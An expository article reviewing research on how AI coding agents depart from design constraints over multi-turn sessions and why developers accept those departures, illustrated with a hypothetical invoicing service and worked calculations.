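This gave 80 new-project tasks. Agents attempted each task three times, and 291 automated checks tested how the finished service behaved. Other programs checked whether the code had the required structure, and a run that failed any of these structural checks scored zero.

The models were GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.2, Qwen3-Coder-Next, Qwen3-235B, MiniMax-M2.5, Kimi-K2.5 and Devstral-Small. They ran in one or both of two open-source agent programs, Mini-SWE-Agent and OpenHands. Three of the models attempted only a representative 16 tasks. Eight combinations of model and agent program passed more than half of the checks at the lowest level. Those eight passed an average of 78% of the checks at that level, 67% with one extra requirement, 53% with two and 49% with all three. The average loss was about 30 points, and individual losses ranged from 14 to 45. Dente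 and colleagues presented these results at a conference in October 2026, but newer, stronger models were available by then, so the current loss may be smaller.

This experiment tested the effect of having more requirements. The agent received all of them in its first prompt, and nobody added or corrected anything later, so the experiment didn't measure whether adherence declines over time or what happens when a developer reveals a design gradually. Popular accounts often blur this distinction. A web summary also titled *Constraint Decay*, for example, says that adherence to "initial" constraints "tends to degrade", which suggests that the agent gradually drifts away from them.

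The agents that Dente and colleagues tested mostly obeyed their constraints, although the name "constraint decay" suggests otherwise. When the agents failed, they had typically built the required structure, but the program inside it didn't work properly. Removing the penalty for a wrong structure only reduced the average loss from 30 points to 28. Among 194 failed runs by Qwen3-Coder-Next, the researchers classified 1% as constraint violations and 71% as logic errors, such as database queries that returned the wrong results.

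The experiment shows that keeping to a prescribed structure can result in fewer working features, not that an agent given too many rules drops some of the rules. A developer who responds by asking only for working features may well push the agent to give up the structure, but the experiment ended before anyone could make such a request.

The number of requirements also mattered less than which ones they were. Dente and colleagues compared pairs of tasks that differed in a single requirement:

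| Added requirement | Average change in checks passed |
|---|---|
| PostgreSQL database | −19.3 points |
| SQLite database | −14.3 points |
| Clean Architecture | −9.1 points |
| SQLAlchemy (object-relational mapper for Python) | −1.5 points |
| Sequelize (object-relational mapper for JavaScript) | −0.6 points |

Requiring a database adds work, because an agent without that requirement can use whatever storage is simplest. Much of the loss may therefore come from the harder task rather than from competition between rules. GPT-5.2 even improved with one more requirement, passing 27% of the checks with the layers and PostgreSQL and 48% when it also had to use the mapper. Dente and colleagues think the mapper made it clearer how the program should access its data.

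The framework mattered a lot too. Across three models and all levels, agents passed about half of the checks with Express, Koa and Flask, which leave most things explicit. They passed about a quarter with Django and FastAPI, which rely more on built-in conventions.

Agents also had difficulty with existing code. In another 20 tasks, Dente and colleagues removed features from existing versions of the same service and had agents rebuild those features. These projects already had layers, a PostgreSQL database and a mapper, so the agents had to work out the conventions from the code. The share of attempts that succeeded completely ranged from 13% to 55%. These tasks had no version without the structure, so we can't tell how much of the difficulty it caused.

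DriftBench offers a small test of whether constraints compete with each other. Its briefs have five to eight hard constraints, and the number did not predict how often models broke them under pressure. But that range is narrow and the estimate is imprecise, so the result may not hold for a rules file with 50 entries.

### When small failure rates add up

A project can also end up with broken constraints even though nothing in particular went wrong. Suppose an assistant follows the storage rule in 98% of the decisions where it applies, and each decision is independent of the others. The chance that it follows the rule in all of 100 decisions is:

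0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

So there is an 87% chance of at least one breach, and on average there will be two. A breach becomes more likely than not after 35 decisions. For a 90% chance of getting through all 100 without one, the assistant would have to comply about 99.9% of the time.

Adding constraints makes a breach more likely even if the constraints don't interfere with each other. If three constraints each hold 98% of the time, a change that involves all three complies with all of them 94% of the time, and the chance that 100 such changes in a row all comply is about 0.2%. A developer who sees more breaches after adding constraints might conclude that the assistant is overloaded. To check, the developer would have to count breaches of one constraint before and after adding the others.

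The 98% is an invented figure, and real decisions are not independent. An assistant that follows the rule perfectly in 98 projects out of 100 and ignores it completely in the other two still complies in 98% of its decisions, but its chance of making 100 compliant decisions in one project is 98%, not 13%. Failures cluster in practice. In Dente and colleagues' experiment, MiniMax-M2.5 in OpenHands passed 79% of the checks with all requirements in force. If 291 checks each had an independent 79% chance of passing, a perfect run would practically never happen, but about 8% of the runs were fully successful.

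Clustering can also work against the developer, because one breach makes the next more likely if the assistant imitates a misplaced query that it finds in the project. The calculation is most useful as a warning against judging an assistant by a handful of changes. An assistant with a 98% chance of complying on each change will make twenty compliant changes in a row about two times in three, so such a run doesn't mean that the next hundred will comply.

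### Whether departures keep growing

The word "drift" suggests that output moves further and further from the instructions. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that it tends to level off. They compared a test model with a reference model, GPT-4.1, as a conversation went on. At each turn, they measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' probabilities for the next token. This is zero if the models assign identical probabilities and grows as they differ. Dongre and colleagues describe how the divergence D changes from turn t to the next as:

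Dₜ₊₁ = Dₜ + gₜ(Dₜ) + ηₜ − δₜ

Here g is the systematic change, which depends on the current divergence; η is random variation; and δ is the effect of a correction such as a reminder. If g is positive when the divergence is small and negative when it is large, the divergence settles around the level where g is zero.

In an invented example where g(D) = 3 − 0.5D, with no random part, the divergence starts at zero, rises to 3, then 4.5, then 5.25, and approaches 6. If a reminder lowers it by 1 at every turn, it approaches 4 instead. After a single reminder, it drops once and then climbs back towards 6. On this model, a developer has to keep repeating a constraint to get a lasting benefit.

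Dongre and colleagues tested three older open models, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B and Qwen2 7B. In one task, a model had to keep rewriting a passage as exactly three bullet points in an academic tone while the user asked for a more conversational style and personal anecdotes. In another, models played customers in simulated shopping and airline conversations. The divergence fluctuated but did not keep growing over these short conversations. In the customer conversations, reminders of the goal at turns 4 and 7 reduced the average divergence by 6% to 12%. Another model rated how well the replies fitted the goal on a five-point scale, and its average scores rose from 2.7–2.9 to 3.3–3.4 with the reminders.

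The evidence that reminders lower the level at which divergence settles is mixed. With reminders, the estimated level fell from 20.4 to 17.6 for Llama 8B but rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for Llama 70B, even though Dongre and colleagues call the downward shift consistent. Their evidence that a force pulls divergence back is also weaker than it looks. They point out that high values tend to precede a fall, but the same would happen if each turn's divergence were a random draw around a fixed level. For Llama 70B, the fitted relationship is almost exactly what random draws would produce. This pattern is still evidence against endless growth, but it doesn't show that the model corrects itself.

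DriftBench's results are partly consistent with this. Kruthof had two models' proposals scored after each turn. Under pressure, Flash-Lite's non-compliance jumped from 42% to 79% at the second turn and then rose only to 87% by the fifth, while GPT-5.4's adherence hardly changed. The complexity of both models' proposals kept rising. The two researchers' results on reminders also conflict less than they seem to, because a reminder can bring a model's probabilities somewhat closer to the reference and still leave one constraint broken, which is enough to count as non-compliance in Kruthof's measure.

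Neither study followed a project through hundreds of changes, and a settled level may still be unacceptable. An assistant that consistently misplaces a query in one change out of 50 has stopped drifting in Dongre and colleagues' sense, but after 500 changes the invoicing service would contain about ten misplaced queries unless someone had found and moved them.

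## What happens when a design is given one correction at a time

Dente and colleagues gave their agents every requirement in the first prompt, and Kruthof's simulated users never changed the brief. But developers often ask for a feature, look at the code, and only then notice a part of the design they hadn't mentioned. By then, the assistant has already written something in its place.

### How an early assumption survives correction

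When a request leaves something open, the assistant has to ask or assume. Early commitment means that it assumes, writes code based on the assumption, and later edits that code without reconsidering the assumption, so the code still depends on it after the developer's corrections.

Suppose the invoicing developer asks for a button that records a customer's payment. In the developer's design, each payment is a separate record, and the business rules use those records to decide whether an invoice is settled. The developer hasn't told the assistant this, because so far every customer has paid in full. The assistant assumes one payment per invoice and writes a query in the web part that sets the invoice's `paid` column to 1.

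The developer objects to the query's location, so the assistant moves it to the storage module. Next, the developer explains that customers can pay in instalments. The assistant adds an `amount_paid` column and sets `paid` once that amount reaches the total. Then the developer wants staff to see each instalment, and the assistant adds a table of payments. The storage module now contains this:

```python
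def record_payment(invoice_id, amount):
    db.execute("INSERT INTO payments (invoice_id, amount) "
               "VALUES (?, ?)", (invoice_id, amount))
    db.execute("UPDATE invoices SET amount_paid = amount_paid + ? "
               "WHERE id = ?", (amount, invoice_id))
    db.execute("UPDATE invoices SET paid = 1 "
               "WHERE id = ? AND amount_paid >= total", (invoice_id,))
```

Every correction worked. But the program now keeps track of payment in three places, and a database query in the storage module decides whether an invoice is settled. If someone later adds a way to delete a mistyped instalment, they have to remember to adjust both columns as well. With the whole design in the first request, the assistant could have written this:

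```python
# storage module
def record_payment(invoice_id, amount):
    db.execute("INSERT INTO payments (invoice_id, amount) "
               "VALUES (?, ?)", (invoice_id, amount))

# business rules
def is_settled(invoice, payments):
    return sum(p.amount for p in payments) >= invoice.total
```

To get from the first version to the second, the developer has to spot the assumption and tell the assistant to stop storing whether an invoice is paid, because asking for another feature won't make that change.

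Extending existing code can be reasonable, since a developer who asks for a small change usually wants one, and a human programmer might well have added the same columns. But the code doesn't record which parts the developer chose and which the assistant filled in, so the assistant can't easily tell them apart in a later session.

### Evidence from conversations

The idea that models commit too early comes largely from Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. They split 600 complete instructions into pieces, covering six kinds of task, including writing Python functions and database queries. One maths problem became a vague question about when a boy would be ready for a snowball fight, followed by separate messages about how fast he made snowballs, how many he needed and how fast they melted.

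Fifteen models received each instruction from a simulated user, either all at once or one piece per turn. They scored 39% lower on average when the pieces came one at a time. When a single message listed the same pieces as bullet points, the models kept about 95% of their scores on the original instruction, so rewording the instruction into pieces explains little of the loss. The models were also much less consistent when they received one piece per turn. A model's best and worst scores for the same instruction then differed by about 50 points out of 100.

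Laban and colleagues also found that models scored lower on the coding and maths tasks when they gave a complete answer early. Conversations averaged 30.9 when the first complete answer came in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. They suspect that early answers contain wrong assumptions that conflict with what the user says later. Even when the final Python code was correct, it was 27% longer than correct code written from a complete instruction, as one would expect if models patch old answers. But the researchers didn't control when the models answered, so the conversations with late answers may have differed in other ways.

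In another, more convincing test by Laban and colleagues, the simulated user repeated all the pieces in one message after giving the last one. This raised GPT-4o's average on four tasks from 59.1 to 76.6, but the model scored 90.9 when it got the same list in a fresh conversation. The latest message contained every requirement both times, so the earlier conversation itself seems to have caused some of the drop in score. The researchers therefore advise users to combine their instructions and start a new conversation.

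Li, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested whether the model's own earlier answers cause the problem. They gave the same kinds of task to five models, including the newer GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, and all five still did worse when the instructions came in pieces. The researchers then replaced every earlier answer in the finished conversations with "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again.

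This raised the average score by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score for writing calls to other programs rose by 0.223, but the score for code fell by 0.133, so earlier drafts of code apparently helped more than they hurt on average.

They also replaced one answer at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 63.7% of these, at least one replacement improved the result. That figure somewhat overstates the effect, because each conversation got about six attempts and a model can do better on a second try by luck. In a smaller test with one model, though, replacing an answer still beat rerunning the conversation by an average of 0.085. So some early answers do make later ones worse, but discarding everything the model has written is a crude remedy, especially for code.

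These were short conversations about small, self-contained tasks. The models didn't edit a project, so the experiments can't show what happens to modules that an agent wrote fifty requests earlier.

### A project built over sixty requests

In *When the Specification Emerges*, Yan, Chen and Zhang (2026) tested this on whole projects. They call the effect SLUMP, short for "faithfulness loss under emergent specification", and define it as how much less closely the final program matches the intended design when the agent learns the design gradually than when it has the full specification from the start.

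The researchers randomly chose 20 recent machine-learning papers and had a language model break their methods into 371 components that someone could check in code. For each paper, the model also wrote a script of about 60 coding requests that started with a vague idea and gradually revealed the method. Claude Code and Codex each built every project twice, once from the script and once from a single prompt containing the complete paper.

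The researchers scored the finished programs using three measures:

- **Component faithfulness** is the average score of a project's components. A component scores 0 if it is absent, 1 if it is wrong, 2 if it is a simplified version, 3 if it does the same job in a different form, and 4 if it closely matches both the method and its intended place in the program.
- **Reuse** is the share of the functions and classes offered by standalone modules that the code which assembles the program actually uses. It runs from 0 to 1.
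- **The combined score** gives the other two equal weight: ½ × (faithfulness ÷ 4) + ½ × reuse.

| | Component faithfulness | Reuse | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, whole paper at once | 3.031 | 0.303 | 0.530 |
| Claude Code, request by request | 2.718 | 0.149 | 0.414 |
| Codex, whole paper at once | 3.245 | 0.289 | 0.550 |
| Codex, request by request | 3.242 | 0.148 | 0.479 |

For Claude Code, the combined scores work out as follows:

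At once: ½ × (3.031 ÷ 4) + ½ × 0.303 ≈ 0.530

Request by request: ½ × (2.718 ÷ 4) + ½ × 0.149 ≈ 0.414

Lower reuse accounts for 0.077 of Claude Code's 0.116 gap, or about two-thirds, and lower faithfulness accounts for the rest. Codex implemented the components almost equally well either way, but its reuse also fell by about half, which explains nearly all of its 0.071 gap. The combined score was higher with the full paper on 16 of the 20 projects for Claude Code and on 14 for Codex.

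One of the projects was a neural network for modelling large biological molecules. By turn 40 of 97, the requests had specified how each layer should update three kinds of data, including the atoms' coordinates. The agent wrote a module for this. When it later assembled the full network, it bypassed the module, left out the coordinate update and calculated another update differently. When the same agent was given the whole paper at the start, it kept all three updates in one module.

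The agent got the component right and then failed to use it. This differs slightly from early commitment, in which an agent relies too much on what it wrote before. In the invoicing service, the equivalent would be a correct `overdue_invoices` function in the storage module and a reminders page that runs its own query instead of calling it. A developer who checks that the function exists and has a passing test would think the correction had worked. In Yan and colleagues' gradual runs, the share of tests that passed was only weakly related to the combined score. The agents had written those tests themselves, so the tests may only have confirmed what the agents built.

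The fall in reuse may look worse than it is. Some steps in the scripts explore alternatives or replace one module with a better one. An agent that follows these steps but doesn't delete the old module will score lower on reuse, even if the final program correctly uses the new one. Unused modules are still clutter, but leaving them in is a less serious problem than ignoring part of the design.

The two conditions also differed in more than timing, because the control received the whole paper. An audit found that the agent could work out nearly every component from the requests, but that the requests stated only about two-thirds of them unambiguously. Some of the gap may therefore come from the requests being less explicit than the paper. Another limitation is that a language model scored the components, although its scores agreed closely with those of two human annotators on a sample.

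More importantly for steering, nobody reacted to the agent's code. A model wrote the scripts as if each previous request had succeeded, so the simulated user never noticed a bypassed module or asked for it back. Yan and colleagues also scored only the final programs, so their results don't show when the losses occurred or whether the losses grew steadily. SLUMP measures how much is lost when a design is revealed gradually, and a developer who inspects and corrects the code might do better. Adding a tool that kept a record of the design outside the conversation recovered much of Claude Code's loss, so the loss is at least partly avoidable.

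### Different routes to the same requirements

When instructions arrive gradually, an agent may misread the long history of additions and changes, or the code it has already written may get in its way later. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) isolated the first problem in *SpecPath* by showing agents the complete history before they wrote any code and always starting them from a fresh copy of the project.

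One task concerned a function that looks up stored secrets such as passwords. If a required secret is missing, the function must report an error; if an optional one is missing, it must return a default value or nothing. In the direct version, the agent received these rules. In another, the user first asked for the old behaviour and then replaced that request with the same rules. Wu and colleagues used five such tasks, each based on a real change to a public project, and ran seven models in two agent programs, with three repeats.

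Average success was 78.8% with the direct version and 78.7% across the four alternative histories. But success on one version didn't guarantee success on the others. In 100 cases, an agent succeeded with the direct version and the researchers had usable results for all four alternatives. In 35 of those cases, it failed on at least one alternative:

| History | Failures in the 100 cases |
|---|---|
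| The user states the same requirements twice | 19 |
| The user gives a temporary rule and later cancels it | 13 |
| The user spreads the requirements over several messages | 11 |
| The user gives an old rule and later replaces it | 8 |

It's tempting to conclude that agents are easily confused by the way a developer arrives at a design. But agents also vary from run to run when nothing changes. The failure rate across the four alternatives was about one in eight. If an agent fails one time in eight purely by chance, four attempts will include at least one failure about 41% of the time:

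1 − (7/8)⁴ ≈ 0.41

Chance alone could therefore produce a figure like 35 out of 100. The controls don't show how often these agents would fail if they were given the direct version again. Plain repetition, where the user hadn't changed anything, produced the most failures, which is also consistent with chance. Wu and colleagues acknowledge the random variation and don't claim to have found the cause.

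The unchanged average is arguably more useful. If giving instructions gradually does no harm on average when the agent waits for all of them, the losses in the other experiments may come mainly from answers and code produced along the way, which would fit early commitment. But five tasks are too few to rule out a moderate effect, and the models and tasks differ from those in the other experiments.

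### Whether corrections repair the program

Judged only by whether the features work, giving requirements gradually can even be better. Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, tested 12 models in Claude Code on 61 tasks in existing projects. In one, a user of a drawing program wanted connected shapes, and later wanted the connecting lines to reroute when someone dragged a shape. Each model worked under three conditions:

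| How the agent received the requirements | Tasks completed, all models | Tasks completed, GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 40.3% | 59.0% |
| One request at a time | 51.6% | 68.9% |
| One request at a time, with reports of failures | 64.1% | 72.1% |

This experiment and SLUMP measured different things, which may be why their results seem to conflict. Feng and colleagues checked how the software behaved, not how the agent had structured it. An agent that received one request at a time also got more turns to work on the task, and it could focus on one feature and build on a project that already had a structure. Under those conditions, a developer could see features start working one after another while the design got worse, although neither experiment measured both.

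Other results vary by model. In *FronTalk* (2026), a benchmark for building web pages through conversation, GPT-4o did better with gradual requests, while Qwen3-Coder-480B did better with a single prompt.

Individual corrections often failed to fully fix even the software's behaviour. When a project failed its checks at some stage and the agent received a report of the problem, the agent got everything working within two corrections only 15.4% of the time. Among successful repairs of a single requirement, 20.9% still left another stated requirement unmet. Of the requirements that had worked, 11.4% failed when the researchers later rechecked them.

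*Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found something similar on a smaller scale. Six mostly older models worked through eight successive requests on each of 542 small Python functions. Depending on the model, 40% to 73% of the functions lost behaviour that had been correct earlier. In the 384 failures the researchers examined, the main problem was new code that conflicted with earlier requirements, more than simple loss of context.

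Tests caught all of these failures. A developer correcting the structure of `record_payment` may have no test that shows whether the old assumption is gone, so it is reasonable to expect structural repairs to be at least as unreliable. Nobody seems to have measured this directly.

### When the developer edits the code directly

After several failed corrections, a developer may decide it's quicker to fix the code by hand and let the agent continue from there. Developers often change code during a session. Tan, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Touch*, analysed a public collection of real coding sessions and found changes attributed to the user in 59% of them.

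They then tested what agents do when such an edit is wrong. Nine models worked on 200 repair tasks from real projects. When an agent reached the relevant code, a simulated user changed a few lines there and sent a message about the change. The edit looked plausible but conflicted with the task. The user could do this up to three times. The researchers had checked that even a known correct repair would fail the tests with the user's edit in place, so the agent had to notice the conflict and override it.

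The share of tasks solved fell by 7.7 percentage points on average. GPT 5.5 lost 1.3 points and Qwen3-Coder-480B lost 16.5. Edits that didn't conflict with the task changed the share by only −0.1 points across seven of the models, so the interruption itself didn't cause the drop. In a test with four models, the edit without any message lowered the results for every model, while the message alone changed them by between −2 and +3 points, so the user's message didn't cause the drop either.

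Tan and colleagues examined runs that failed on tasks the same model had solved without interference. In 63.3% of these runs, the user's conflicting code was still active at the end. This happened in more than 70% of the failed runs for MiniMax M2.7, MiniMax M2.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, but in only 17.2% for Claude Opus 4.8. Opus more often replaced the user's code with a wrong fix of its own.

These agents may have deferred to the user too much, or they may not have noticed the edit. Keeping the code may also have been reasonable, since a user who edits a file and mentions it may have changed their mind about the task. The experiment treats the original task description as correct, but in real work the developer might want the newer edit.

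This kind of deference is welcome when the invoicing developer rewrites `record_payment` by hand. But if the developer removes the `paid` column from that function and forgets that the overdue page still reads it, an agent that leaves the edit alone may also leave the page broken. The developer therefore can't assume an edit is right just because the agent kept it.

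## Why developers accept departures from their own design

A developer can notice that code departs from the design, care about the design and still accept the code. Suppose the invoicing developer has read the overdue page, which works, and recognised that the query in the web part breaks the first constraint. Correcting it takes time now, and the correction may fail or break something else. Leaving it takes no work today and will create work later only if that part of the program changes.

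### When every acceptance seems to save time

In an invented example, an assistant puts a query where the design doesn't allow one. The developer would need 15 minutes to explain the problem, wait for a new version and check it. If the developer accepts the query instead, someone will later spend 10 minutes finding and updating it when they change how the service stores invoices. Considered on its own, each acceptance seems to save 5 minutes.

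But departures can interact. If the reminders page also runs its own query, with its own version of what "unpaid" means, anyone who changes one page has to check it against the other. Say this takes 2 minutes for each earlier departure. The first departure then costs 10 minutes, the second 12 and the third 14. The total for *n* departures is:

10n + 2 × n(n − 1)/2 = n² + 9n

Correcting all of them costs 15n.

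| Departures | Correcting them all | Accepting them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 3 | 45 minutes | 36 minutes |
| 6 | 90 minutes | 90 minutes |
| 10 | 150 minutes | 190 minutes |
| 20 | 300 minutes | 580 minutes |

Accepting six departures takes as much time in total as correcting them, but accepting the fourth adds 16 minutes of work, more than correcting it would. The best policy here is therefore to accept the first three and correct the rest, which takes 9 minutes less than correcting all twenty. Accepting all twenty takes 280 minutes more than correcting them.

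The 5-minute saving is misleading because it leaves out interactions between departures. With twenty departures, each one interacts with nineteen others, so correcting any one of them would have saved 10 + 2 × 19 = 48 minutes of later work.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If each departure interacted with at most two earlier ones, none would add more than 14 minutes of work, and accepting a departure would always take less time than correcting it. The example also assumes that the storage code will change. If there is only a 50% chance of that, the totals become equal at 21 departures instead of six. The same happens if a correction takes 30 minutes instead of 15, perhaps because the first attempt fails. The developer might also be able to move all twenty queries into the storage module together, in less time than twenty separate corrections would take. Postponing the work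 is then sensible, provided that somebody eventually does it.

Accepting a departure is right when the code is a prototype that the company will throw away next week, when the departure is isolated and nobody expects the code to change, or when the assistant's structure turns out to be better than the developer's. But a developer who only compares 15 minutes with 10 will accept the code every time, even when none of these conditions holds.

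### How developers value later savings

Technical debt refers to design choices that are convenient now but make later changes harder. In *Temporal Discounting in Technical Debt*, Becker, Fagerholm and colleagues (2019) surveyed 33 employees of two Greek software companies to find out how developers weigh such choices. They focused on temporal discounting, the tendency to value an outcome less because it is further in the future.

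The respondents imagined that they were ahead of schedule and had five working days to spend. They could build a planned feature or integrate a library that added no features but had a 60% chance of saving work over the rest of the project. For projects lasting from one to ten years, they gave the smallest saving that would make them choose the library. A saving of 8.3 days would, on average, offset the five days spent integrating it, since 0.6 × 8.3 ≈ 5.

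Most respondents wanted a bigger saving for longer projects. Becker and colleagues converted the answers into annual discount rates:

discount rate = ln(later amount ÷ earlier amount) ÷ years between them

For example, someone who wants 10 days in a one-year project and 20 in a two-year project has a rate of ln(2), or about 69%. The median for that step was roughly 70%. Answers varied widely, and a few people didn't discount at all.

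Discounting at this rate would distort the decision in the invoicing example. If the 580 minutes of later work were a year away, they would feel like about 288 minutes today (580 × e^(−0.7)). That is less than the 300 minutes needed for the corrections, so accepting all twenty departures would still look like the better choice.

Fagerholm, Becker and colleagues (2019), in *Temporal Discounting in Software Engineering*, repeated the questionnaire with 129 people, mostly professionals, and found the same pattern. Respondents who had been responsible for more kinds of work, such as testing, architecture and maintenance, discounted future outcomes less. Age, training and years of work experience made no detectable difference.

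The questionnaire may exaggerate the effect, though. A library has more time to save work in a ten-year project than in a one-year project, so it's reasonable to expect more from it. One respondent in the first survey wanted the library to save, every year, as much work as adopting it took, which isn't necessarily a sign of impatience. The respondents also answered a hypothetical question about a library, without an AI assistant or a finished page in front of them.

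### Biases in observed coding sessions

In *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Zhou, Saghi and colleagues (2026) observed seven students and seven professionals for an hour each. Participants worked on a project of their choice while thinking aloud, and used whichever assistant they liked, most often ChatGPT. The researchers divided the recordings into 2,013 actions, such as editing code or writing a prompt. They used 15 categories to label actions that seemed to show a cognitive bias, meaning a systematic departure from sound reasoning, and marked actions as reversed if the developer later undid, redid or discarded them.

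The researchers labelled as biased 456 of the 808 actions that involved a language model (56.4%), compared with 527 of the other 1,205 (43.7%). In their abstract, they describe 56.4% as the share of biased actions that involved a model, but by their own counts that share is 46.4% (456 of 983).

Three of the categories are especially relevant to accepting an unwanted design:

| Category | Actions involving a model | Share of the 808 | Reversed |
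|---|---|---|---|
| Instant gratification | 156 | 19.3% | 29.5% |
| Suggester preference | 102 | 12.6% | 21.6% |
| Fixation | 76 | 9.4% | 43.4% |

**Instant gratification** means choosing an immediate benefit even though it will cause problems later. One participant pasted in styling code from ChatGPT despite doubting that it would work. The code overwrote the existing styles and broke the page. A developer who accepts the overdue page only because it displays the right invoices may be doing the same.

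**Suggester preference** is undue deference to the source of a suggestion, as in automation bias. One participant, who didn't want to deal with HTML, asked ChatGPT for a complete Python solution and pasted it in without reading it. When it failed, he did the same with another assistant until he had code that ran.

**Fixation** means sticking with an initial assumption after the evidence or the task has changed. It includes anchoring and the sunk cost fallacy. One participant hit an error in file-reading code from ChatGPT and kept duplicating the same block of code because she blamed the programming environment, when the actual cause was a wrong file path. In the invoicing service, a developer might keep adding columns to `invoices` because the first version had a `paid` column.

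Fixation had the clearest link to reversed work. Zhou and colleagues also report a statistically significant link for familiarity preference, or favouring tools and approaches one already knows. That result is hard to interpret, because developers reversed 28% of the actions that showed this preference, slightly less than the 29.5% for all actions involving a model. Bias in general hardly predicted reversals, since developers reversed 29.8% of the biased actions involving a model and, going by the published counts, about 29% of the others.

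The other biases may still do harm. A one-hour session can show that pasted code broke a page, but not that a misplaced query will waste someone's afternoon next year. The rate for suggester preference could be low because the suggestions were good or because nobody noticed what was wrong with them.

The sample is small, and the statistical tests treat every action as independent even though each person contributed about 144 actions. One developer who repeats a mistake many times can therefore strongly affect the results for a category. Fixation appeared in the model-related actions of only seven people.

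The labels are also subjective. The researchers inferred biases from what participants did and said, and settled disagreements by discussion. Quick acceptance counts as instant gratification only if it did more harm than good, and as the invoicing example shows, that depends on later consequences an observer can't see. Even saying "thank you" to the assistant could count as a bias, under "humanization".

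The results also do not show that assistants make developers more biased overall. Using ten older categories, the researchers labelled 47.1% of actions in the same recordings as biased, compared with 45.7% in an earlier study of developers working without language models.

The researchers also surveyed 22 other developers about short scenarios. More than half thought that developers often or always use default options without looking for alternatives. Yet the researchers did not identify this bias in any of the 2,013 observed actions. The respondents may have overestimated how common it is, but it is also difficult to observe, because someone who accepts a default may do and say nothing unusual.

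### When a suggestion is merely visible

One early experiment measured the influence of suggestions without anyone having to judge whether a decision was biased. Lee, Sarkar and Blackwell (2024), in *Predictability of identifier naming with Copilot*, asked 12 computer science undergraduates to define Java interfaces, which list the operations that a part of a program offers. The students had to name the interfaces and their operations. Each student did one task under each of three conditions:

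- Copilot was on, and a keystroke accepted its suggestion.
- Copilot's suggestions were visible, but the student had to type out any name by hand.
- Copilot was off.

Four students named each concept under each condition. The researchers used entropy to measure how varied the names were. It is zero if all four students choose the same name and 2 bits if they choose four different ones. For an interface that reads and writes data, all four students with Copilot on chose `DataSource`, as did all four who could only see its suggestions. The four without Copilot chose `Datum`, `GetAndSet`, `Manipulator` and `QueryData`.

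Across all the concepts, average entropy was 1.04 bits higher with Copilot off than with it on, and 0.90 bits higher than when suggestions were visible but couldn't be accepted with one key. The difference between the two Copilot conditions was small and not statistically significant, so most of the effect came from seeing the suggestions.

Developers may accept departures from their own design partly because improving on an adequate suggestion takes effort. Three students thought they could have come up with better names than Copilot's, but "it just wasn't worth the effort". Students replaced Copilot's first suggestion 11% of the time, compared with 26% for the first name they typed themselves when Copilot was off. One student, who cared a lot about naming, found it harder to work with Copilot on because it felt like "fighting to break free" of the suggested names.

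More predictable names aren't necessarily worse. For a game character that moves one square at a time, most students using Copilot chose the reasonable name `Movable`. Students without Copilot chose names ranging from the confusing `Move` to the very informative `TakesSingleStep`. Lee and colleagues suggest that Copilot reduces the number of both very bad and very good names.

This experiment has limited bearing on architecture. The students were inventing names as they went rather than keeping to a design they had already chosen, and a name is easier to change than the dependencies between modules. But it shows that disabling one-key acceptance may not be enough to protect a developer's own ideas.

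### Anchoring and fixation in software design

Anchoring could affect a design in much the same way. A developer who sees the assistant's structure first may only adjust it, without asking what structure they would have chosen. Designers use the related term "design fixation" for getting stuck on a limited set of ideas. Experiments in other design fields have produced contradictory results on whether generative AI reduces or increases fixation, according to *Inkspire* (2025), a paper on an AI sketching tool.

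No experiment seems to have directly tested whether an assistant's proposal makes developers abandon an architecture they had already chosen. *Debiasing Architectural Decision-Making* (2025) is an experiment on architectural decisions with students and practitioners, but it did not involve AI. Researchers could similarly test an assistant's influence by having developers write down a design, randomly showing some of them a working program with a different structure, and recording how much of the original design each developer keeps.

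The closest observations come from *The Role of LLMs in Collaborative Software Design* (Jackson, Cha and colleagues, 2026). In this study, 18 pairs of software professionals had up to 90 minutes to design a bicycle-parking app for a university campus, including its architecture and database. The pairs could use a chatbot based on GPT-3.5 however they liked, and 16 used it for the design.

Many pairs started from the chatbot's answer, which the researchers say anchored the design early and limited exploration. Only three pairs sought alternatives, by repeating a prompt or clearing the conversation. One pair asked the chatbot to choose a framework and adopted its choice. Only four pairs told the chatbot about constraints or decisions they had made elsewhere, so it often could not follow the design the pair had in mind.

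However, most participants checked the answers carefully against the requirements, corrected mistakes and kept only the parts they wanted. The study also had no comparison group without a chatbot, and people often settle on their first idea even without AI. The sessions took place in 2023 and early 2024, when the tools were much weaker.

*Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance* (Saghi, Huang and Chattopadhyay, 2026) compared how twenty students each completed two programming tasks with Copilot, running GPT-4.1, and two without any outside help. Each pair had one algorithm problem and one small system-design problem, such as building a calendar that handles scheduling conflicts.

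The students came up with ideas less often, and spent less time doing so, when they had Copilot. One described the temptation: "I could just stop thinking at any moment". Valid solutions to the algorithm problems were also much more alike with Copilot. The average distance between numerical representations of the code was 44.9% smaller.

On the system-design problems, the average distance was 15% larger with Copilot, but the difference wasn't statistically significant and its direction varied between problems. So the experiment provides no evidence that Copilot made the designs more alike. The students may still have departed from their own designs, since each could have accepted a different suggestion. The problems were also small enough to solve in a single file in about 15 minutes, which left little room for architecture.

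Some students kept control of the approach while delegating the code. Of the 16 who had Copilot write most of their code, 11 examined the code's quality and checked that it followed the approach they had in mind. Saghi and colleagues also found that students who came up with the ideas themselves and used Copilot to implement or check them had more moments of insight and produced more varied solutions than those who left the thinking to Copilot.

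### Noticing a problem and leaving it

Developers may also accept a departure because they have lost patience. Boussioux, Zhao and Cho (2026), in *One Tool, One Taste?*, analysed nine recordings of graduate students building business websites with Lovable, a tool that generates sites from written requests. The students talked as they worked, so the researchers could compare their spoken comments with their requests to Lovable.

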